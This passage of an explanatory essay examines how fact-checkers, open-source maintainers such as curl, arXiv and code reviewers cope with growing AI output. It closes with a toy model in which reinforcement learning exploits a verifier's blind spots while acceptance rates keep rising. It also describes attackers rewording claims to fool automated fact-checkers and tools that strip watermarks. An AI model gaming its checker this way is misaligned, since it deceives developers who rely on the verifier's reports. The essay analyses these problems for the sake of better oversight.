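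Garfinkel and Dafoe do not discuss false information, but fact-checking looks more like missile defense than like fixing software. An unchanging program has a finite number of flaws, but people can always make up new false claims. Debunking a claim also doesn't fully neutralize it, since many people who saw it never see the correction. If fact-checkers catch 90 percent of false articles in time, 10 out of 100 get through, and if false articles and fact-checking both grow tenfold, 100 out of 1,000 get through.

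Whether those 100 articles do ten times the harm depends on how people choose what to read. If a reader picks articles at random from 1,000 true ones and whatever false ones get through, the false share of their reading rises from 1 percent to 9 percent. A reader who sticks to two careful newspapers sees almost no change. Simon, Altay and Mercier believe most people are like the second reader. The worry about swarms and chatbots is that AI could make more people resemble the first.

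Defenders can improve their position by targeting fake accounts and broad narratives, which are fewer than individual falsehoods. Fake accounts are far fewer than their posts, and a platform that removes a network of them stops all of its future posts without checking whether any are true. Musser expects the difficulty of hiding such networks to limit the size of operations even when content is nearly free. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that the details of a false story matter less than the broad narrative it supports, so one well-researched refutation may answer many versions of it.

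All of this assumes that somebody pays for the defense. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* objects to applying Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to ordinary companies because many of them invest little in security. In a UK government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The incentive to defend against false information may be even weaker, because the platforms best placed to remove fake accounts bear only part of the harm those accounts do.

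## What fact-checking costs and how it can be made cheaper

Micallef et al. (2022) interviewed 21 fact-checkers from 19 countries for *True or False* about how they research corrections. One, from Kazakhstan, described checking a claim that a Canadian think tank had ranked the Hong Kong police the sixth most reliable in the world in 2019.

### One claim at a fact-checking desk

Fact-checking starts with choosing a claim. All the interviewees monitored several channels, such as television, political speeches and social media, and took requests from readers. They missed some viral claims because there was too much to follow. Software now does part of this work. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* describes AI models that label each claim in the day's news and score how likely it is to be worth checking.

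The fact-checker then traces the claim to its source. In the Hong Kong case, he had to find out whether the think tank existed, whether it was Canadian and whether it had published such a ranking. The source might also have been "just the imagination of a person on Twitter".

If the ranking exists, he has to read the study behind it. Sixth place means little if the study covered only seven countries, or if its criteria had nothing to do with reliability. Most interviewees also consulted outside data or experts at this stage.

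Finally, he writes an article that explains the evidence, gives the claim a rating such as "false" or "misleading", and publishes it. The fact-checker from Kazakhstan allowed half an hour for writing and another half hour for editing and posting. Some desks take longer. According to Full Fact's *From deepfakes to conspiracy theories*, a writer and a reviewer pass each piece back and forth until both are happy, and then the same happens with a subeditor.

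Fact-checking organizations also do work that doesn't appear in their articles. Juneja and Mitra (2022), in *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking*, interviewed 26 people from 16 teams. Some worked on getting articles in front of readers, and others pressed governments to publish better statistics, because in some countries the figures needed to check a claim are out of date or unavailable.

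This care seems to produce consistent verdicts. The American fact-checking outlets Snopes and PolitiFact gave the same rating to 521 of the 749 claims that both had checked. Almost all of the other 228 ratings differed because of rating scales, emphases or dates, and only one was a real contradiction.

### Labor, money and delay

*Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (Fan, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that a professional needs between 15 minutes and a day to check one claim. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* gives a total of about 840 fact checks and related pieces for that year, and the newsletter News Machines reports that the charity has 15 full-time journalists writing fact checks. Each journalist therefore produces about 56 pieces a year, or roughly one every four working days. This is longer than that estimate, but it includes time the journalists spend monitoring the news,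 asking for corrections and carrying out investigations.

Prices are harder to find. By Nieman Lab's generous estimate, Facebook spent $2 million on fact-checking in the United States in 2019. American fact-checkers completed 302 checks of Facebook content in January 2020, according to figures quoted by Tech Policy Press. At that monthly rate, Facebook paid about $550 per check. The figure is rough because it combines data from two years and the fact-checking organizations had other income. Even so, it is about 3,000 times the 18 cents it cost to check an article with Huang and colleagues' AI agent.

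Data from Hoaxy, a 2016 tool for tracking links on Twitter, showed that the sharing of corrections lagged 13 hours behind the sharing of false claims. People sometimes misquote this lag as the time a fact check takes. A check that takes one hour can still appear days late if nobody notices the claim or the fact-checkers have other work. Of the 54 checks of Facebook posts that PolitiFact published in January 2020, only nine appeared within 24 hours of the post, and 23 within a week. Hiring more people could shorten the delay without reducing the work each check takes.

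The number of fact-checking projects is falling. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects worldwide on June 1, 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. In 2025, ten projects started and more than 30 stopped. Of the 141 organizations in the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), 62 percent had ten or fewer full-time employees. During 2025, 38 percent cut staff and 23 percent added some. In January 2025, Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking program, but its programs elsewhere still provided about a third of the organizations' revenue on average.

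Many fact-checking projects label their articles with a shared tagging system. In the first five months of 2025 they tagged about 38,000 articles, or roughly 250 a day worldwide. Full Fact's software alone detects perhaps half a million checkable statements a day.

### Cheap claims and expensive ones

The easiest claim to check is one that somebody has already checked. Full Fact's *How does Automated Fact Checking work?* explains that the organization's staff look for an earlier check first, and may not need a new one if the claim only paraphrases one already checked. This works only if fact-checkers can find each other's results, so *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) recommends tools that show what people have already checked.

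Quotations and published figures are also fairly easy to check, because a recording or an official table can settle them. *Scrutinizer* (2020) describes a tool that helps experts compare statistical claims with the underlying data. In a test with seven experts, those using the tool took less than half as long on average as those working by hand. The majority verdict of any three of them was always right.

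A correct figure can still mislead. In 2025, the British government celebrated a "massive increase" in hospital appointments. The increase was real, but Full Fact found that it was smaller than the increase a year earlier, under the previous government. Reputable sources can also copy each other's mistakes. When Full Fact investigated a claim that the UK has the 12th largest "female health gap" in the world, the libraries of both houses of Parliament and two leading medical journals were among those that issued corrections.

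Claims about causes take more work to check. Official statistics can show that crime fell after a city hired more police, but not what would have happened without the extra officers. Checking claims about intentions may require private documents, and a claim about what two people said alone in a room may be impossible to settle.

Negative claims are hard to confirm for the same reason as claims that a program has no flaws. One diary entry can disprove "the minister never met the company", but confirming it means accounting for every meeting. The amount of work can therefore depend on whether the claim is true. If someone says the minister did meet the company, a photograph could confirm it quickly, but if the story is invented, the fact-checker has to search for a meeting that never took place. Someone who wants to waste a fact-checker's time can choose claims like this.

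### Automated fact-checking

Most automated systems check facts in steps. Suppose an article says, "The mayor, elected in 2019, cut crime by 30 percent by hiring 200 police officers." A language model first splits this into separate claims: the mayor won election in 2019, crime fell by 30 percent, the city hired 200 officers, and the hiring caused the fall. For each claim, the system searches for evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it. It then combines the verdicts into a judgment of the whole article.

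Each step can go wrong. If the first step leaves out the causal claim, the system may approve the sentence after checking only the easy parts. The search can also return evidence about a different question. Fan and colleagues' data include the claim that higher courts overturn close to 80 percent of rulings by the Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court. One source gives a typical reversal rate of about 70 percent for such courts, and another gives 2.5 reversals per thousand Ninth Circuit decisions. The 70 percent figure covers only the few cases that the Supreme Court agrees to review, while the 2.5 per thousand covers all decisions. A system that overlooks this difference could judge the claim either true or false.

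Errors also accumulate when the system combines its verdicts. If it wrongly rejects 5 percent of true claims, makes these errors independently, and calls an article false when any claim fails, it will reject about 40 percent of entirely accurate articles that contain ten claims.

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, a system that follows these steps using a language model and Google Search. Checking one long answer cost 19 cents, compared with $4 for human annotators. SAFE's verdicts matched the annotators' on 72 percent of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE correct in 76. The comparison favored SAFE because it could search the whole web, while the annotators had worked from Wikipedia. The claims were mostly simple facts about people's lives, and the annotators were not professional fact-checkers.

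Claims that professional fact-checkers have chosen to check are harder to verify. In AVeriTeC, a 2025 competition on such claims, systems had to use freely available models and take less than a minute per claim on a single graphics processor. If renting the processor costs $1 an hour, each claim costs less than 2 cents to check. The winning system scored 33 percent on a measure that required both suitable evidence and the right verdict. DEFAME, another 2025 system, used the larger GPT-4o and reached the right verdict on about 70 percent of a similar set of claims. But about 60 percent of those claims were false, so labeling every claim false would have scored only about 10 points lower.

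Those systems relied on models that are now outdated. *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI answers about the news, gives its AI judge the date each answer was written, so the judge is less likely to mark an answer wrong because of something that happened later. The developers adjusted this judge to match the verdicts of fact-checking experts on about 200 claims and set aside about 300 others for testing. A new topic may need new expert labels, so the automated check still requires some human work.

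The AI tools that most people use for quick checks are less reliable. In November 2025, both the chatbot Grok and Google Lens's AI summaries misidentified fake images as genuine pictures of an attack on a train in Huntingdon, England. Such a mistake can be worse than no check at all. In an experiment published in 2024, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people a language model's verdicts on political headlines. The model correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people significantly better at telling true from false. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

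An attacker can also exploit a system's errors by rewording a false claim until the system calls it true, and then advertising the verdict, as *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) describes. If the system wrongly accepts 5 percent of false claims and each rewording is an independent attempt, the attacker has a 64 percent chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. At 18 cents each, 20 attempts would cost $3.60.

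### Helping people check

Software can also prepare the evidence and leave the verdict to a person. Fan and colleagues had a model turn each claim into a few questions, such as "Who invented Social Security?", and search the web for answers. Crowd workers who received these questions and answers were 10 percent more accurate than those with only a search bar, and slightly faster. Volunteer fact-checkers who received them were 4 percent more accurate and took about 20 percent less time.

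*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) gave 22 ordinary readers tools for examining an article based on data, including an automatic check. They spent about 24 minutes each and reached six verdicts on average, or one every four minutes. They rated 71 percent of the claims as verified, 17 percent as misleading and 11 percent as impossible to verify. Four minutes per verdict is not long for an article that matters to a reader, but few people would spend that time on everything they read.

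Social media companies can divide fact-checking among many volunteers. On X, users write short notes about misleading posts, and a note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026), in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, reviewed 21 studies of social media fact-checking. They conclude that such notes are faster than professional checks and can cover more posts, but readers generally trust professionals more. Many notes never appear because too few raters on both sides support them, and others appear after the posts have done most of their spreading.

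Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 how much this delay matters. Reposts of a post on X fell by nearly half once a note was attached, but by only about 12 percent over the post's whole life. These figures suggest that roughly three-quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared.

Since July 2025, X has also let AI programs draft notes, although people still decide which ones to publish. This speeds up writing notes but not rating them. If writing a note takes three hours and collecting enough ratings takes 12, instant drafting cuts the delay from 15 hours to 12. But the delay could grow if raters have many more drafts to read. Community Notes' own researchers warned in 2025 that this could happen, and that raters might approve AI notes that are persuasive but wrong.

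Brandtzaeg and colleagues favor having volunteers find and annotate posts and professionals review those that reach many people or could do serious harm. This would reserve expensive professional review for the cases where a mistake matters most.

### Choosing claims by likely harm

Fact-checkers already consider harm when choosing which claims to check, but largely by intuition. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) offers a more systematic method, based on 250 inaccurate or misleading claims and how those that led to real harm differed from similar ones that did not.

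Fact-checkers using the method consider whether a claim would leave people with a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a specific harm, and whether those people have the means and motive to act on it. The number of believers needed depends on the harm. One believer was enough for an armed attack on a Washington pizza restaurant that a conspiracy theory had linked to child abuse, but a damaging boycott of a large company would take thousands. A few falsehoods can do harm even if nobody believes them, for example by distressing a traumatized person they describe.

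If assessing a claim's potential harm took 15 minutes and a full check took four hours (both figures are invented), fully checking all 112 of the AI-generated examples in Full Fact's study would take 448 hours. Assessing all of them and fully checking only the 46 with substantive potential for harm would take 212 hours.

This overstates the saving, because a fact-checker can't be sure that a claim is substantially false without doing at least some of the check. In practice, the saving has to come from dropping claims, before checking them, that would have very little effect if they were false and people believed them.

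Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the method since 2024. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who studied one trial concluded that it can help focus limited resources on the most urgent claims. An International Fact-Checking Network newsletter reports that Full Fact has built it into a tool that scores claims at scale. But Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that it is hard to get different fact-checkers to apply the method consistently, and that researchers still need to compare its predictions with what happens. Until they do, nobody can say how many harmful claims the method would lead fact-checkers to skip.

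### Teaching the techniques of persuasion

Another way to save work is to teach people something that applies to many claims. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) analyzed 214,646 claims that 236 organizations had checked in 51 languages. They used a language model to help identify 48 persuasion strategies, which they sorted into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65 percent of the claims. Conspiracy theories, fear and fabricated information often appeared together.

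Guo and colleagues turned these findings into a briefing and added a reminder that a persuasive style does not prove a claim false. They tested it on 749 American adults, who each rated the believability of 20 claims from 1 to 7. The researchers measured how much higher people rated true claims than false ones. On average, this gap was 0.23 points larger with the briefing than without it, which was not statistically significant. For claims about unfamiliar topics, the gap was 0.42 points larger, with a 95 percent interval from 0.03 to 0.80.

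The briefing worked better on a language model. GPT-4o-mini, answering as simulated American adults, rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones without the briefing and 2.06 points higher with it. The claims were about events after the model's training data ended, so the model could not check them from memory.

The same knowledge can help attackers. When Guo and colleagues gave the strategies to a model that was writing false claims, simulated readers found the claims up to 0.26 points more believable. Briefing the readers more than canceled this increase, but the researchers did not test these claims on people.

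Briefings are attractive because people can use them on claims that nobody has checked yet. However, the measured benefit to people is small, and it may be overstated because fewer people finished the longer briefings. More than three-quarters of the claims in the database were false or misleading, so the analysis shows how often false claims use a strategy, but not how much less often true ones do. True claims can use the same strategies, as when a doctor appeals to authority and fear by warning that smoking causes cancer.

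### The cost of general suspicion

A defense can look effective because it makes people believe fewer falsehoods, even if they also believe fewer true claims. Suppose someone reads 95 true stories and five false ones and believes them all. If a warning then makes them reject ten of the stories at random, they will reject, on average, 9.5 true stories and 0.5 false ones.

Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people already doubt true news more than they believe false news, and that some efforts to fight misinformation increase this doubt. Their own briefing did not have this effect on people, whose average belief in true claims stayed between 5.08 and 5.09 whichever briefing they received. The reminder about persuasive style may have helped, because without it the briefing lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's belief score for true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and did not lower its score for false ones.

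Suspicion also helps people who want to deny the truth. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues found that politicians could regain support by falsely calling a real scandal misinformation. This worked when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. If people come to expect fake videos, video may become less effective against false denials, and honest sources will need an easy way to show that their material is real.

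### Checking where something came from

A *digital signature* can provide part of that proof. A newspaper creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. It computes a signature from the secret key and an article's text. Anyone can check the signature with the public key in a fraction of a second, and the check fails if even one letter of the article has changed. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key.

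The signature therefore reliably shows who signed the article, but not whether the article is true, since the signer may be mistaken or lying. It does let readers ask whether the signer has a good record, which is easier to answer than whether the article is true.

*Provenance records* extend this idea to photographs and video. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of the file's origin and edits. Even an intact record can mislead, because a camera will correctly sign a photograph of a screen that shows a fake image. In September 2025, a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an image that it had not taken. The signature was valid, so Nikon had to revoke the certificates it had issued.

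More often, the record gets lost. A screenshot does not include it, and many platforms remove it from uploaded files. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. Since authentic files lose their records too, a missing record is not good evidence that a file is fake.

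A *watermark* is harder to lose because it is part of the content. In one method for text, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the language model favors one half. Ordinary text would use favored words about half the time, so a 200-word text would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of containing at least 150 of them. If someone rewrites a watermarked text of that length and leaves only 110 favored words, it becomes harder to identify, because about 9 percent of ordinary texts would score at least as high. Short posts are hard to identify even without rewriting, because at least 15 of 20 words would be favored by chance about 2 percent of the time. A platform that used that threshold to check a million human-written posts of 20 words each would wrongly flag about 20,000.

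Image watermarks usually survive cropping and compression, but they often don't survive a deliberate attack. UnMarker, a removal tool presented in 2025, reduced the detection rate of the most resistant watermark its developers tested to 43 percent. In a 2024 competition, the winning team removed about 96 percent of the watermarks while keeping image quality high.

An attacker doesn't need to remove a watermark if they can use a freely available model that never adds one. Watermarks therefore work best for identifying content from people who aren't trying to hide its origin. An attacker can also copy some watermarks onto a real photograph to make it look AI-generated.

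## When output outgrows the people who review it

People who maintain software or run a scientific archive have less choice than fact-checkers about what to review, because others send them work and expect an answer.

Suppose a software team spends two hours checking each report of a security flaw. In a month with 100 reports, 30 of them valid, the team spends 200 hours, or 6.7 hours per valid report. If AI raises the number of reports to 1,000 and only 35 are valid, the team needs 2,000 hours, or 57 hours per valid report, although each report still takes two hours to check.

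A team that still has only 200 hours can read 100 of the 1,000 reports. If it picks them at random, it will find three or four valid ones. Now suppose software screens the reports first, passing 90 percent of the valid ones and 10 percent of the invalid ones. About 128 reports remain, and reading them all would take 256 hours, or about 8 hours per valid report. In 200 hours, the team would find about 25 valid reports.

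Screening helps much less when most reports are valid. If 900 of the 1,000 were valid, the team would spend only 2.2 hours finding each valid one, but it would still need 2,000 hours to read all 1,000, plus the time to fix 900 flaws. The open-source project curl has had both problems within a year.

### Fake reports, then real ones

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described how its security team worked in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). The team's seven members received three or four reports a week. Assessing one took anywhere from hours to several days, and usually occupied several people. Only a small fraction of the reports identified a real vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

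curl had paid rewards, or bounties, for valid reports since 2019. Language models made it easy to write a convincing report without finding anything. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include one that blamed a function that did not exist for a crash that did not happen, and backed this up with invented debugging output.

Stenberg first tried less drastic measures, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day under new names. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough. On January 26, he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the rewards would stop at the end of the month.

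Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the fabricated reports had almost disappeared by spring. Ending the rewards may have caused this, but AI models were also getting better at finding real flaws. Google was still running a rewards program for open-source software in October, when it temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the program after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The contrast suggests that rewards attract fabricated reports, though the two programs may also attract different people.

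curl's relief did not last, because accurate reports replaced the fake ones. Stenberg's weekly report of October 24, 2026 describes a stretch of about ten new reports a day, roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier. If each took four hours to assess (an assumed figure), ten a day would occupy five people full time. Stenberg's slides note that better reports take longer to assess, and that several people often report the same flaw because they run the same tools.

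### What a working example proves

In November 2026, curl received 45 reports at once from a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which the project had asked to join. Each came with a *reproducer*, a piece of code that triggers the problem. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
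| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

About 91 percent of these reports identified a real problem, but only 11 percent identified a vulnerability, partly because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability. At two hours a report, the team would have spent 2.2 hours per real problem and 18 hours per vulnerability.

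A reproducer proves that the program misbehaves, but not that the misbehavior could hurt anyone, which depends on how people use the program. Stenberg observes that AI tools often find combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Building a reproducer used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a flaw, and now takes "a prompt or two". Maintainers therefore have less trouble confirming that a bug exists, and spend their time deciding whether it matters.

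The security company Contrast Security has estimated what such decisions cost. In an example that Stenberg quotes, an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, so each finding would cost about $36 to review, compared with 9 cents to generate. The half hour is an assumption, and Contrast Security sells security products, but even at five minutes each, the review would cost almost 70 times as much as the scan.

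### Why maintainers can't ignore the reports

Ignoring unknown contributors is riskier for a software maintainer than for an editor, because the editor loses some good articles while the maintainer may leave users open to attack. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). A screen that loses a tenth of valid reports is worthwhile if the lost reports are minor, but not if they include flaws like these.

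curl cannot simply dismiss minor vulnerabilities either. If it refuses to list a real one in the public catalog of known flaws, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it. Since October 26, curl has instead asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this does not reduce the work per report but lets more people share it. Users bear part of the cost, because attackers can read about a flaw before a fix is available.

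Other programs have cut back for different reasons. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its rewards because of invalid AI-generated reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. The Internet Bug Bounty, which has paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped taking submissions in March 2026 because AI was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. Until then, 80 percent of its money rewarded finding flaws and 20 percent supported fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a volunteer-run project, relied on that program to fund its own rewards and had to stop paying them, though it still accepts reports.

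### arXiv's limit on papers

arXiv is a free archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic scholarly standards. In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

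Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

Since October 1, each person can submit at most two papers to arXiv per calendar month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Rejected papers count toward it, as theHigherGeometer points out, so a careless submission uses up one of its author's two submissions for the month. But the limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

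Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This doesn't show that the limit failed. October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1 percent. The limit also applies to each person, not to the total, so about 21,100 people submitting two papers each could produce October's record. A better test would be whether moderators now spend less time on papers from the most prolific authors and whether other papers wait less.

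### Reviewers who use AI

Overloaded reviewers can also save time by having AI write their reviews. ICLR, a leading AI conference, received about 19,500 papers for its 2026 meeting, up from about 11,600 the year before. Pangram Labs, which sells software that detects AI-written text, examined all 75,800 reviews of those papers. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that the company had classified 21 percent of the reviews as fully AI-generated, compared with about 1 percent of the papers.

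The number of reviews kept up with the number of papers, but nearly 16,000 of the reviews may have involved little human judgment. That doesn't prove those reviews were worse, since human reviewers were already inconsistent. In 2021, another AI conference, NeurIPS, had two committees separately judge the same 882 papers, and they disagreed about whether to accept 23 percent of them. A conference would have to run a similar test on AI reviews to find out whether they are an improvement.

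### Making submitters pay

Most remedies make bad work harder to submit or easier to reject, but each also excludes some people with good work to offer.

Maintainers can require a certificate with each report, such as a reproducer that triggers the flaw. Someone who has found nothing can't supply a reproducer that works, and a maintainer can run one in minutes. Nextcloud asks for screenshots, which are weaker evidence because AI can fake them. Requiring reproducers excludes people who notice a real flaw but can't trigger it reliably, for example because it depends on split-second timing. AI has made reproducers easier to build, so the requirement now excludes fewer honest reporters but also does less to limit the number of reports.

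Caps on submissions make people choose their best work. The curl project now limits each contributor to two open proposed code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. Such caps hold back productive, honest contributors, while dishonest ones can get around them by opening more accounts.

A deposit that submitters lose if reviewers reject their work would make mass submission expensive. Suppose a program pays $500 for a valid report, and a fake has a 2 percent chance of fooling the reviewers. A submitter then earns an average of $10 per fake. With an $11 deposit, the submitter would lose an average of about 80 cents instead. An honest reporter with a 50 percent chance of success would still expect to make about $245. If the program paid no reward, the same reporter would expect to lose $5.50, so a deposit suits programs that pay and would drive away volunteers. Submitters would also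 lose deposits over honest disagreements. If curl had refunded deposits only for confirmed vulnerabilities, Anthropic would have lost 40 of its 45 deposits, even though 41 of its reports identified real problems.

Reputation requirements save reviewers from reading work by people with a poor record or none. Node.js has introduced one based on Signal, a score that the security-reporting platform HackerOne calculates from how a person's earlier reports fared. Since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author; before that, an academic email address was enough. Banned users can't get around such requirements by opening new accounts, but the requirements also make it hard for talented newcomers to submit work.

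Automated screening places no burden on submitters and mainly saves reviewers' time. But it rejects valid work that the software flags as unusual, and people who can submit repeatedly may learn what gets through.

### The measurability gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu's economic model, introduced earlier, treats these queues as part of a general problem. The model assigns every task two costs:

cost to automate = complexity / (computing power × available knowledge)

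cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time / expert's experience

Complexity here means the number of hard-to-measure factors a correct result depends on. Feedback time is how long a mistake takes to become apparent, which may be seconds for a program that won't run and years for an investment. Experience makes results easier to verify because experts can often foresee a bad outcome without waiting for it.

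Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience level of 10. Verifying a task with a feedback time of two hours costs $20. If the feedback time is 2,000 hours, verification costs $20,000, even if the expert spends only an afternoon on it. Catalini and colleagues justify this by arguing that the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known. This calculation probably overstates the cost of verifying slow but unimportant tasks, because the cost of responsibility should depend on how much damage a mistake could do.

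*Agent measurability* is the share of all tasks that AI can do for less than the human wage, and *human measurability* is the share that cost less than a set budget to check. The *measurability gap* is the first share minus the second.

Suppose that out of ten tasks, six are worth automating and five are affordable to verify, with four in both groups. The measurability gap is 60 percent minus 50 percent, or 10 percent. But two of the ten tasks are worth automating and too expensive to verify, so the share at risk is 20 percent. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this difference and call those two tasks the "runaway risk zone". In the other zones, either people can afford to check the AI's work or AI is still too expensive to use.

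### Why human review might not last

Catalini and colleagues argue that having people review AI's work is unstable, because automation gradually removes the experience that reviewers need. In their simplified model, experience settles at this level:

experience = (share of time on routine work + share of time on practice) / yearly rate of loss

If people spend 40 percent of their time on routine work and 10 percent on deliberate practice, and lose 5 percent of their experience a year, their experience levels off at 0.5/0.05, or 10. If AI takes over most of the routine work and people spend only 10 percent of their time on it, their experience eventually falls to 4. At the same wage, each check then costs two and a half times as much. To keep their experience at 10, people would have to spend 40 percent of their time on practice, for example in simulations.

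Experts also speed up their own replacement, because each correction they make can become training data for the next model. An individual expert gains little by refusing the work, since a competitor will accept it.

Some evidence supports the first step. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The study shows that fewer young people are getting routine work, but it does not yet show that there are fewer competent reviewers.

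The argument also depends on the equation's assumption that routine work and practice build experience but reviewing does not. Under that assumption, a programmer who spends all day finding faults in AI-written code would learn nothing from it. That seems too pessimistic, though reviewing may teach less than writing, particularly to someone who has never written much code. If reviewing teaches even half as much as routine work, the decline would be much smaller.

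One objection is that AI can make checking cheaper too. Catalini and colleagues allow for this by letting firms use whichever is cheaper, a human check or an AI check whose cost falls as computing power grows. They respond that AI checkers can share blind spots with the AI they check, as discussed earlier, but they assume this effect is large without measuring it. In Davidson and colleagues' basketball test, two companies' models shared many errors, but the second model still caught many of the first model's errors.

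In the model, any check that a machine can carry out, such as a software test, also counts as production, not verification. Verification therefore needs human time by definition, but this doesn't show how much human checking will remain. For a proof in Lean, people have to check little more than the statement of the theorem, while for curl they still have to judge every reported bug.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

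AI companies now face this problem with their own software. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which cites the company's securities filing. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

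If reviewing a day's code from one engineer took 20 minutes in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much at the same pace would take 15 hours. Engineers must therefore be reading much faster, skipping some of the code or relying on software to check it.

Anthropic uses AI for some of this review. When it released an AI code reviewer in March 2026, it reported that the share of its proposed code changes that received substantive comments had risen from 16 to 54 percent after it began using the tool. The increase suggests that human reviewers had been missing problems or had not had time to comment on them. Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the tool's findings as incorrect, so it rarely raises false alarms, but neither figure measures how many faults both the tool and the engineers miss.

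That number matters most when the person who submits the code hasn't understood it. Stenberg suspects that some people who send AI-written changes to curl don't understand them. If he's right, the project's reviewers may be the first people to think those changes through. At an AI company, the reviewer may be the only person who thinks a change through.

A company could estimate how many faults its reviewers miss by planting known ones in proposed changes and counting how many get through. It could also count the faults that surface after release, but some take months or years to appear, and by then engineers may have written a lot of other code that depends on the faulty code.

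## What happens when a model is trained against its checker

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the verifier accepts, so over many rounds it can find the verifier's errors much as a deliberate attacker would, though nobody intends this. A verifier that is accurate on ordinary outputs can therefore fail during training.

### A toy case

Suppose 20 percent of a model's outputs are correct, 79 percent contain ordinary errors and 1 percent contain errors in the verifier's blind spot. The verifier accepts 95 percent of the correct outputs, 5 percent of the ordinary errors and all of the blind-spot errors. Before training, its verdicts are right 94 percent of the time.

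Each round of training multiplies every group's share by its acceptance rate and then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent. These are the results, in percent:

| Round | Correct | Ordinary errors | Blind-spot errors | Outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 79.0 | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 79.3 | 16.5 | 4.2 | 80.4 |
| 3 | 94.4 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 95.2 |
| 60 | 48.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 97.6 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 89.4 | 99.5 |

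Training first removes the ordinary errors, so the share of correct outputs peaks in the third round. After that, almost all the remaining errors are blind-spot errors, which the verifier accepts slightly more often than correct outputs, so they gradually replace the correct ones. The correct share falls below half in round 59. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model was still improving.

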